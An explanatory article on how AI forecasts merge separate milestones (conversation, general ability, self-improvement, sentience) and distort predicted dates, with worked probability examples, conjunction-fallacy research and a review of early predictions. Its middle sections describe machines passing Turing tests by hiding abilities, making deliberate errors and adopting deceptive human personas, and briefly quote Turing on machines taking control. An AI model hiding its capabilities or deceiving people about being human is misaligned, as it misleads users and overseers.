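# How merging separate AI milestones into one threshold distorts forecasts

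## What are the four milestones, and how do forecasts merge them?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually name a year by which machines will have reached "human-level AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "the singularity". Computer scientists have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and polls of researchers, prediction websites and AI companies now produce them too. These phrases cover at least four different milestones. A machine might pass for a person in conversation, have the general ability to do most of the mental work that people do, improve AI by itself, or be sentient, meaning that things can feel good or bad to it. Bundling means treating two or more of these milestones as one event with one date.

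The habit of merging milestones goes back to the 1955 document that gave the field its name, a proposal by John McCarthy and three colleagues for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. As the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, its introduction listed using human language, self-improvement, forming abstractions and creative thought as aspects of one problem, and did not define intelligence. This did little harm in a research agenda, since different people could work on different items. A forecast needs more care, because someone eventually has to decide whether it came true.

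### The four milestones

Conversational indistinguishability means that judges cannot reliably tell a machine from a person in conversation. The mathematician Alan Turing introduced the idea in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. People now call this the Turing test.

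The evidence for this milestone is how often judges err, which depends on how the experimenters run the game. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave interrogators five minutes to talk with a person and a machine at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of games. In a Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges did about as well as chance. Over 36 games, their final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant in 37 games mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, so the time limit alone may not explain the difference. In a 15-minute version of the Jones and Bergen experiment, interrogators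 identified the newer GPT-5, also with a persona, as the machine in only 41% of games.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broadly human-level ability across many kinds of task. Definitions differ on which humans to compare it with. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the term for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each weighted at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

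This kind of breadth is the main evidence for general ability. Researchers more often look at results across many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts the AI researcher François Chollet's objection that benchmark scores measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. On that view, the best evidence of general ability is how efficiently a system learns something new to it.

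Recursive self-improvement means that AI improves AI, and the improved systems do so in turn. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the full version as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor autonomously, and says that this had not happened by mid-2026. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims that people often run together:

- AI assists research.
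- Improvements in AI strengthen that assistance.
- The research process becomes autonomous enough to keep improving itself.

Most of the evidence so far concerns AI R&D automation, the share of AI research and engineering that AI systems do themselves, which is the measurable part of the milestone. According to Anthropic, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In one of the company's experiments, Claude-powered agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of it in about a week. But humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. This is strong evidence for the first claim in the list but provides little evidence about the third.

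Evidence for the third milestone would have to show AI improving the research process itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) points out that AI can make a lab's products more efficient while the efficiency of its research process stays fixed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the loop sustains itself only if each gain in research ability raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next step. In that paper's model, this doesn't happen at any particular level of intelligence, because it also depends on how hard the remaining discoveries are. A middling system could meet the condition in a field full of easy discoveries, while a brilliant one might not in a field where few discoveries are left.

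Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Recursive self-improvement could produce it, but the two are separate milestones. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence even more strictly, as roughly a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. They describe four routes to it: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement. The first three do not require recursive improvement. Recursive improvement can also happen without leading to superintelligence, because experiments still take time, energy and money, and the gains from repeated self-training often level off.

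Sentience is the capacity for subjective experience, including pleasure and suffering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness. A system has phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like to be that system, and access consciousness if information is available to it for reasoning and controlling its actions. Sentience also requires the experience to be pleasant or unpleasant.

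Evidence of sentience is much harder to find. A model that has learned from human writing can produce sentences about pain whether or not it feels any, so what it says about its feelings is weak evidence. Researchers instead look for features that are important in theories of consciousness, such as a model of oneself or the monitoring of one's own thinking. *Engineering Sentience* (Demin, Webb and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a definition that engineers could build to, which requires certain sensory signals to be both persistent and qualitative. If this definition is right, engineers could check a design for sentience, though anyone who doubts that the right functions are enough for feeling will not accept the check.

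### Four systems that separate them

A program that could chat with anyone for an afternoon but forgot everything by the next morning would do well in a Turing test, but no employer could train it. GPT-5 came fairly close to this in 2025, when Hendrycks and colleagues gave it full marks for reading and writing and zero for storing long-term memories. The Turing test does not detect this weakness because the interrogator cannot demand a practical demonstration of the abilities contestants claim.

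A machine that designs experiments, writes the code and builds better successors would fail the Turing test if it answered every question instantly and correctly, because a judge would unmask it within a minute. Turing foresaw that a machine's "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic would give it away, and replied that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose. In his sample dialogue, the machine waits about 30 seconds and then gets an addition wrong. An able machine therefore passes only if it hides what it can do. GPT-4.5 passed or failed depending on its instructions. It was taken for the human 73% of the time with persona instructions and 36% without them, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. A machine that can do AI research need not have general ability either. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI", which can run the whole cycle of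 AI research without human input, separately from AGI, and note that some important types of AI could arrive before or after AGI.

A third machine might be a small robot that suffers when damaged and can do almost nothing else. Most people already accept this combination in animals. A mouse, for example, can presumably feel pain but cannot hold a conversation. On Demin and colleagues' account, sentience depends on the character of certain sensory signals and does not require broad competence.

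The last system does every office job well but feels nothing. *Agentic Large Language Models* allows for such a system, arguing that capacities such as spatial orientation and reasoning about other minds can in principle exist without consciousness or sentience. This is the most disputed of the four separations. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that some researchers consider self-awareness a necessary part of AGI, in which case the last system is not AGI. There is also a practical argument for a link. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the features that would make AI more generally intelligent are largely the ones that some theories treat as signs of consciousness. But the same paper warns that the overlap may come from how researchers chose the signs, since the theories grew out of the study of humans and other mammals with rich mental lives. General ability and sentience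 may turn out to arrive together, but a forecast that gives them one date from the start assumes this before it has been shown.

### How forecasters state a date

A careful forecast of any of these events is a probability distribution over dates, which gives the chance that the event will have happened by each year. The median date is when that chance reaches 50%. For example, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100 that AGI exists. They included superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions, and two groups of specialists. Convergence Analysis, an AI safety research group, has summarised the results.

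| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date (interpolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 21% | 75% | about 2077 |
| AI domain experts | 9% | 46% | 87% | about 2055 |
| General existential-risk experts | 10% | 48% | 90% | about 2052 |

The participants did not supply the median dates in the last column. These come from drawing a straight line between the participants' probabilities for 2050 and 2100. For the superforecasters, this gives 2050 + 50 × (50 − 21) ÷ (75 − 21) ≈ 2077. The true curve may not be straight, so the probabilities show only that the median is between 2050 and 2100. The median also doesn't show the 25% chance the superforecasters gave to the event happening after 2100 or never. A forecaster who gives an event less than a 50% chance of ever happening has no median date for it.

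Sometimes a forecaster gives a probability for only one date. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% or greater chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His forecast covers a single milestone and implies a median date no later than the end of 2028.

To score such a forecast, people need resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding whether and when the event has happened. The criteria for Clark's forecast would have to specify, for example, whether the AI must choose the training data as well as run the training, and whether the event still counts if a human approves the budget. Forecasts often merge milestones because their criteria combine them or because they have no written criteria.

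### Three forms of bundling

A joint threshold is a forecast event that counts as reached only when several conditions are all met. The AI Impacts surveys, large polls of AI researchers, use one called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those tasks include AI research and jobs that consist mostly of talking to people. If a machine had surpassed the world's AI researchers but could not yet match a good nurse, HLMI would not have been reached. The date of a joint threshold is therefore the date its last condition is met.

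A proxy threshold uses one measurable milestone to stand for others that nobody measures. Turing openly replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with his imitation game, and said that one could play it without first solving the mysteries of consciousness. Concluding that a machine thinks or feels because it passed brings back questions that Turing had set aside. The tournament question about Bostrom is also a proxy, since it uses one philosopher's opinion to stand for the state of the technology. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used profit, treating AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion of it. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. A proxy can make a forecast too early or too late, depending on whether it is reached before or after the milestone it stands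 for.

The third form is the undefined label, a term such as "AGI" that forecasters are left to define for themselves. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, surveyed 1,099 members of the US public. According to Convergence Analysis, the median answers were two years until AGI, five until human-level AI and five until superintelligence. These answers are hard to interpret as a view about machines, because they put AGI three years before human-level AI and superintelligence at the same time as human-level AI.

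Specialists may not agree on what AGI means either. The essay *agi (disambiguation)* traces the term's meanings from Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise it and included a reasonable degree of self-understanding, to OpenAI, which uses it for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used sources from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems already constitute AGI against several families of definition, and the result depended on the definition. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on human psychometric tests or on how efficiently a system learns did not, and economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One author did all the scoring, and another might place a definition differently,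 but their wording shows that the definitions disagree. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same machines in the same years and still report AGI dates decades apart, and the average of those dates would not be the date of any event either had in mind.

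## How does merging milestones move a predicted date?

Suppose a forecaster thinks three AI milestones each have an even chance of arriving within ten years. If the forecaster merges them into one event, its median date could be three years away, ten years away or more than twenty, depending on what the event requires and whether the milestones tend to arrive together.

### A joint threshold waits for its last condition

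To work out the dates, we assume that each milestone's arrival time follows an exponential distribution. This means that until a milestone arrives, its chance of arriving in the coming year stays the same. With a median of ten years, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is 0.5^(t/10), which is 50% after ten years and 25% after twenty. Real technologies probably don't behave this way, since progress accumulates, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic short. We also assume that the milestones are independent, so the arrival of one does not change the chances of the others.

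If a joint threshold requires all three milestones, the chance that it has been met after t years is (1 − 0.5^(t/10))³. After ten years this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. It reaches 50% after 22.8 years, when each milestone has a 79.4% chance of having arrived. If any one of the three is enough, the chance that none has arrived is 0.5^(3t/10), which falls to 50% after 3.3 years. Two people could therefore agree about every milestone and still report dates almost 20 years apart if one means the first arrival and the other means the last.

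How far merging moves the date depends heavily on whether the milestones arrive independently. If all three always arrive at the same moment, the first arrival is also the last, and every median is ten years. In an intermediate case, there is a 50% chance that one breakthrough delivers all three together and a 50% chance that they arrive independently.

| How the milestones are related | Median for any one of them | Median for each | Median for all three |
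|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.3 years | 10 years | 22.8 years |
| 50% chance of arriving together | 5.5 years | 10 years | 16.5 years |
| Perfectly correlated | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |

The effect of merging milestones therefore depends on how strongly their dates are correlated. A forecaster who expects conversation, general ability and AI research to come from the same advances in computing power and training can use one date for all three with little distortion, but the distortion is larger for one who thinks they depend on different discoveries.

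But correlation makes little difference when the milestones have very different dates. Suppose the three medians are 5, 10 and 40 years. If the milestones are independent, the median for reaching all three is about 43 years. If they are perfectly correlated, so that fast progress on one always means equally fast progress on the others, it is 40 years. Either way, the joint forecast is mostly a forecast of the slowest milestone. The joint median can never be earlier than the slowest milestone's median, whatever the distribution or the correlation.

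Adding more conditions also moves the date later. With ten independent milestones instead of three, each still with a median of ten years, the median for reaching all of them is 39 years. HLMI covers every task, so it has far more than ten conditions, though many of them are surely correlated.

### A proxy can have the right median and still mislead

A proxy and the milestone it stands for can have the same median arrival time and still arrive years apart. If both have a median of ten years and are independent, the proxy is as likely to arrive after the milestone as before it, and the median gap between them is also ten years. This is because, under the exponential assumption, the median wait for the second is still ten years when the first arrives. A forecaster could therefore date the proxy correctly and be wrong about the milestone by a decade.

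The error is more predictable when the medians differ. If the proxy has a median of 5 years and the other milestone a median of 20, the proxy has an 80% chance of arriving first. People who treat the two as one event would therefore usually announce it too early, and in half of those cases the other milestone would still be at least 20 years away. High correlation shrinks these gaps only if the two milestones also have similar dates.

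### An undefined label can produce a date that nobody meant

Suppose half of a survey's respondents take "AGI" to mean a chatbot that passes for human, and give a median of 5 years. The other half take it to mean a machine that can do every job, and give a median of 50 years. If the organisers average the two probability distributions, again assumed to be exponential, the pooled chance of "AGI" reaches 50% after 13 years, which matches neither group's median. By the respondents' own estimates, there is then an 84% chance that the chatbot exists and a 16% chance that the machine that can do every job does.

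The pooled date can also move when nobody's forecast for either milestone has changed. If the share of respondents who hold the easier meaning rises from 30% to 70%, the pooled median falls from about 26 years to 8. A researcher who ran the survey twice might conclude that respondents now expected much shorter timelines, when they had only changed how they used the term.

Some surveys ask each respondent for a single date and report the middle answer, which is even less stable. If 51 of 100 respondents assume the easier meaning, the middle answer is 5 years, but if only 49 do, it is 50 years.

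### How bundling changes a forecaster's score

Bundling also affects the grading of old forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident forecast of the wrong outcome scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score for several forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

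If a forecaster gives each of four independent events a 90% chance, the implied chance that all four happen is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If three happen and one doesn't, the joint forecast gets a Brier score of 0.656² ≈ 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Graded separately, the forecasts for the three events that happened score 0.01 each and the fourth scores 0.81, for an average of 0.21, which is a little better than always answering 50%.

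| Events that happened | Score of the joint forecast | Average of the separate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The joint score is the same whether the forecaster missed one event or all four, so it makes a near miss look worse than it was and a complete miss look better. It is still the correct score if the question was whether all four events would happen, but it leaves out most of what one could learn from the outcome.

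Comparing the two columns directly is also misleading, because the joint question is harder to predict. If 90% is the right probability for each event, the joint event has a 66% chance, and the forecaster should expect to score 0.09 on the separate questions and about 0.23 on the joint one. Exactly three of the four events would happen 29% of the time, so a forecaster whose probabilities were right could easily get the 0.43 in the example.

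The 66% figure assumes the events are independent. If they are correlated, the forecaster has to multiply the chance of the first by the chance of each later event given that the earlier ones have happened. If the first has a 90% chance and each later one then has a 97% chance, the chance of all four rises to 82%. With no assumption about correlation, four events at 90% each can have a joint probability anywhere from 60% to 90%. A forecaster who gives the bundle 90% because every part seems 90% likely is therefore assuming that either all the parts happen or none do, and would score 0.81 in the example.

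### Why a detailed forecast can seem likelier

Adding a condition can never make an event more likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction rule, and people often break it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda, who is single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most of the students (85%) chose the second option, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. It was less common, at 36%, among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated the two statements on a scale.

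The students don't seem to have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would have made their answers correct. When Tversky and Kahneman reworded the first statement to make clear that it covered feminist and non-feminist tellers alike, 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as likelier. In 1980, they also asked 93 people about the tennis player Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title. Seventy-two percent thought that if he reached the next final, he would be more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Another group nearly always interpreted these statements literally when matching them to sequences of sets won and lost.

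Their forecasting experiments are closer to the case of AI. Each person judged only one version of a question about 1983, either an outcome alone or the same outcome with a possible cause added. The students were undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, and the forecasters were 115 participants in an international forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. The figures are geometric means, a kind of average that limits the influence of a few very high answers.

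| Who judged | Outcome | Outcome alone | Outcome with the added cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (cause: an earthquake in California) | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (cause: Russia invades Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% (cause: a dramatic rise in oil prices) | 0.22% | 0.36% |

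The professionals who read about both the invasion and the diplomatic break gave that scenario more than three times the probability that their colleagues gave the break alone. None of the forecasters contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. Similarly, most people who answer a survey about "human-level AI" are asked about the whole bundle but not about each part separately.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people answer these questions from impressions instead of calculating probabilities. In Linda's case, they judge how well a description fits her, and "feminist" improves the fit. In the forecasts, the added event supplies a reason for the outcome. People can easily see why relations might collapse if Russia invades Poland, and this raises their estimate for the whole scenario, although the invasion itself is unlikely. The causal link seems to matter. When the researchers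 asked whether a man from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, 58% chose the second option. When the person over 55 was a different, unrelated man, only 29% did.

People do not simply confuse the two probabilities, though. In a version that asked for percentages, respondents who made the error estimated on average that 45% of the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Another group, asked what share of the men over 55 had had one, said 59%. The stronger number seems to anchor the other.

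A story about AI can work the same way. "AI systems take over AI research, improve themselves quickly and become superintelligent by 2035" is less probable than "AI systems become superintelligent by 2035", since it specifies how they get there. It may still seem more probable, because each step makes the next easier to imagine. Adding conditions would then make an early date easier to believe while pushing the real date later. Tversky and Kahneman also warn of the converse error, in which people who judge by scenarios underrate an outcome with many unlikely routes, such as the failure of a careful plan, compared with an equally probable chain of likely steps.

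### How common is the error?

The 85% figure is a poor guide to how often people make this mistake in general, because Tversky and Kahneman say they designed their problems to produce it. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the Linda question to students in California and found an error rate of 58%. The rate fell to 33% when they offered $4 for the correct answer, and to 10% among paid students who could discuss the question in groups of three. They concluded that the fallacy is not a serious concern for economics.

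This result is reassuring about people who see both options and have a reason to think about them. It is less relevant to the Istanbul experiment, where participants had no second option to compare. In Tversky and Kahneman's tests, statistical training helped when the comparison was obvious but made no difference when different people judged the single event and the combination. Discussion could also help a group of AI forecasters, but only if someone thinks to ask about the milestones separately.

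A later replication did use separate groups, so each person saw only one description. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated an experiment that Daniel Kahneman had designed with one of his critics, Ralph Hertwig. They asked 1,032 people how many of 100 people like Linda fit the description. The average answer was 9.9 for "bank tellers" and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists". Hertwig had suggested that people might read the second phrase as including everyone in either group, but the stricter phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" produced almost the same answer, 19.6.

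The same participants also judged James, a rebellious man from a bohemian family. They estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like him are Republicans and 15.2 are both Republicans and artists, so the fallacy did not appear. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the fallacy depends on context. People can make this error even when the question is clear, but we can't assume a particular AI forecast contains it without comparing estimates of the whole and the parts.

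Asking about the parts first also reduces the error. In the health survey, 65% of respondents gave the combination a higher percentage than heart attacks alone. When Tversky and Kahneman had a new group first estimate how many of the men were over 55, the share making the error fell to 31%. Asking for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages reduced it to 25%, and doing both reduced it to 11%. The question order is the useful change for AI forecasts because it makes forecasters think about each condition before they combine them.

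### Why listing the parts can move an estimate either way

The extra detail in the conjunction experiments added a condition. A question can also list different ways for the same event to happen, which should not change its probability. For example, "death from an accident" covers the same deaths as "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident". Psychologists call the longer description "unpacked". In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. Unpacking the event being judged usually raises its estimated probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. The estimate rises when the event is unpacked because the list reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten or makes familiar ones more vivid.

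Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found that doctors are also affected in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for two diagnoses and for "none of the above", which they put at 50% on average. The other half had a list that also named three diagnoses from that category, such as appendicitis. Their estimates for those three and the remaining "none of the above" added up to 69%. Gastroenteritis was on both lists, and its average estimate was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

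In another experiment, 52 doctors each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a heart attack patient: dying in hospital, dying within a year, living one to ten years, or living longer. Exactly one of these had to happen, yet the average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. But when medical students judged either the chance that this patient would survive the hospital stay or the chance that he would die during it, the two averages added up to 99%, so people don't simply overestimate whatever they are asked about. The excess appears when the alternatives include several possibilities that the question doesn't name. If different groups of forecasters each judged one decade for the arrival of AGI, their probabilities might well add up to more than 100% for the same reason.

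Later experiments showed that listing examples can also lower an estimate. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that typical examples made no difference and atypical ones reduced the estimate, which support theory could not explain as it stood. For instance, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from a disease. A plausible reason is that people think about the listed examples instead of the more common ones they would otherwise have thought of. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai discuss this explanation in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*.

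The variety of the examples also matters. In four experiments with 1,115 participants, Hadjichristidis and colleagues compared lists of similar examples with lists of varied ones. Some participants judged how likely an Italian businessman was to travel in the next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", while others read "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki" in place of those cities. Overall, participants gave higher probabilities for the varied lists, although both kinds covered the same events.

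In six studies, Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found that a longer description often made an event seem less likely, especially when the details were already easy to think of. The longer description was harder to process, and people took that difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz showed in *A note on superadditive probability judgment* that people's probabilities for a complete set of alternatives can even add up to less than 100%, the opposite of the heart attack result.

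Two lists that look alike can therefore need different corrections in AI forecasts. "Superintelligence through more computing power, new algorithms, large collectives of agents, recursive self-improvement or any other route" lists ways to reach one event, so its probability should be the same as for "superintelligence". "A machine that converses like a person, does AI research and has feelings" adds conditions, so its probability should fall with each one. The experiments don't allow a confident prediction of which way people's answers will move in either case, and few of them involved events decades away. But wording does seem to have large effects on AI forecasts too, since researchers in the AI Impacts surveys have given dates about 70 years apart for HLMI and the full automation of labor, which are nearly equivalent events.

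## Which early predictions treated the milestones as one event, and how did their parts turn out?

The best-known early predictions about AI came from individual scientists and writers, who gave a date and an argument but seldom said how to check the result. To grade them now, we first have to work out which milestones each person treated as one. The six predictions below, made between 1950 and 2014, are not a fair sample of what researchers expected, because people remember bold forecasts and forget cautious ones. Muehlhauser (2016) studied old forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, after encountering the view that AI is prone to repeated over-hype. Six cases can't settle whether that view is right, but they show how the parts of a forecast can come true decades apart.

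### Turing gave a date for five minutes of conversation

In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years programmers could make a computer play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. This forecast covers only whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation, and the standard is weak, since interrogators could still be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

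He also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Neither forecast mentioned consciousness, and because the second was about language and opinion, either could come true without the other.

Turing based his prediction mostly on storage capacity. Estimates for the brain ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He inclined to the lower figures and thought 10⁹ would be enough for the imitation game, about half the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by his estimate. The remaining task was to write the program. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years could fill that much storage (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹) if they discarded nothing. He wanted a faster method and suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it.

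The systems that eventually did well learned from text and feedback, so they resemble Turing's child machine more than the work of sixty programmers. They are also much bigger than he expected. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which would need about 400 times the storage he expected even at one binary digit each.

Later writers have sometimes overstated Turing's forecast. Brooks writes that Turing gave a computer in 2000 a 70% chance of fooling a person, but Turing's text implies a chance of at least 30%. Brooks also takes him to have predicted a machine that thinks as well as a human by that year. Turing did express bolder views in 1951, when he wrote that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. But the passage, as quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), gives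 no date for this.

### Machines met Turing's forecast about 25 years late

In 2014 newspapers reported that a chatbot had passed the Turing test. It played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy called Eugene Goostman and fooled 10 of 30 interrogators after five minutes, according to Korb, a researcher at Monash University. The other 67% identified it correctly, which is within Turing's limit. But with only 30 interrogators, the true share who would be fooled could plausibly be from 19% to 51%. The character also gave the program an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge.

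*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the final version of a 2025 study, provides much better evidence. In their earlier experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), interrogators talked to one witness at a time and took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. The newer study used Turing's harder arrangement, in which the interrogator compares a machine directly with a real person.

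The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each played four games as interrogator and four as the human witness. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages in just over four minutes.

The researchers gave the models one of two prompts. In the shorter one, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they supplied some background, such as recent news. The longer one added a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they also tested ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o with the shorter prompt. If interrogators had failed to spot even ELIZA, it would probably have meant that they weren't trying.

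The fifteen-minute version consisted of 396 games with 205 new Prolific participants. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
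| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Turing's 70% limit corresponds to a share of at least 30% in this table. The models with a persona reach that share in every group. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reach it among the Prolific participants but narrowly miss it among the undergraduates, who may have been able to test each other on campus life. Turing's threshold was low, though, since ELIZA came within three percentage points of it in one group.

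Jones and Bergen use a stricter standard, under which a model passes if interrogators do no better than chance. Both models met it with the persona but not reliably without it. GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the real people. They attribute this to interrogators comparing each witness with their own idea of how humans and machines behave, which a model can fit better than an actual student does.

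A pass is poor evidence of general ability. The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Those who judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that tests like this one are too easy, and that interrogators doing worse than chance shows the experiment was flawed. The second objection is not convincing, because the same groups of interrogators could spot a weak machine, picking out the human in 73% to 82% of the five-minute games against ELIZA. The first is stronger, because the interrogators were laypeople with no training, no feedback between games and no reward for being right, although tripling the time didn't help them much. In the untimed games that Temtsin and colleagues ran, participants nearly always identified the older GPT-4-Turbo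 as the machine.

The May 2026 Finnish experiment described in *Cultural Competence in Context* was stricter in one respect, because judges saw both answers to every question side by side and chose again after each one. They still ended up at about chance. Jones and Bergen say that tests of an hour or more, and tests with experts in AI or psychology as judges, remain to be done. Turing's forecast has therefore come true, about 25 years late, but the evidence does not yet settle whether a machine can pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges know a machine's likely weaknesses and try to expose it.

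His second forecast has done worse, since anyone who said in 2026 that machines think could still expect an argument. Jones and Bergen suggest that their own test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. Dolan (2026) reported the result in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* and warned that a pass shows neither human intelligence nor consciousness.

### Simon put every kind of work under one date

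Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made the far broader forecast in *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". This is a joint threshold, met only when machines can do every kind of human work, including conversation and research.

Simon's confidence grew out of early successes. In a 1957 speech written with his colleague Allen Newell, he had announced that machines that think, learn and create already existed (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). He expected the range of problems they could handle to grow until it matched the range of the human mind. But the first programs worked on problems with explicit rules, such as proving theorems in logic, and their success was weak evidence that machines could learn nursing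 or plumbing.

Simon's wording was more careful in one respect than people usually remember. He predicted what machines would be *capable* of, not whether employers would use them for everything. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) traces Simon's 1960 view of automation to comparative advantage, the idea that people and machines each do the work they are relatively better at, even if one of them is better at all of it. High human employment in 1985 would therefore not have refuted his prediction.

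The forecast failed anyway, because in 1985 machines could not do most human jobs. Its parts have fared differently. Simon had said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* notes that this took forty, until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Machines reached the milestone for short conversations in 2025. At the end of 2026 much physical work still needs people, so the full forecast remains unmet more than forty years after its deadline, although machines have long been able to do parts of it.

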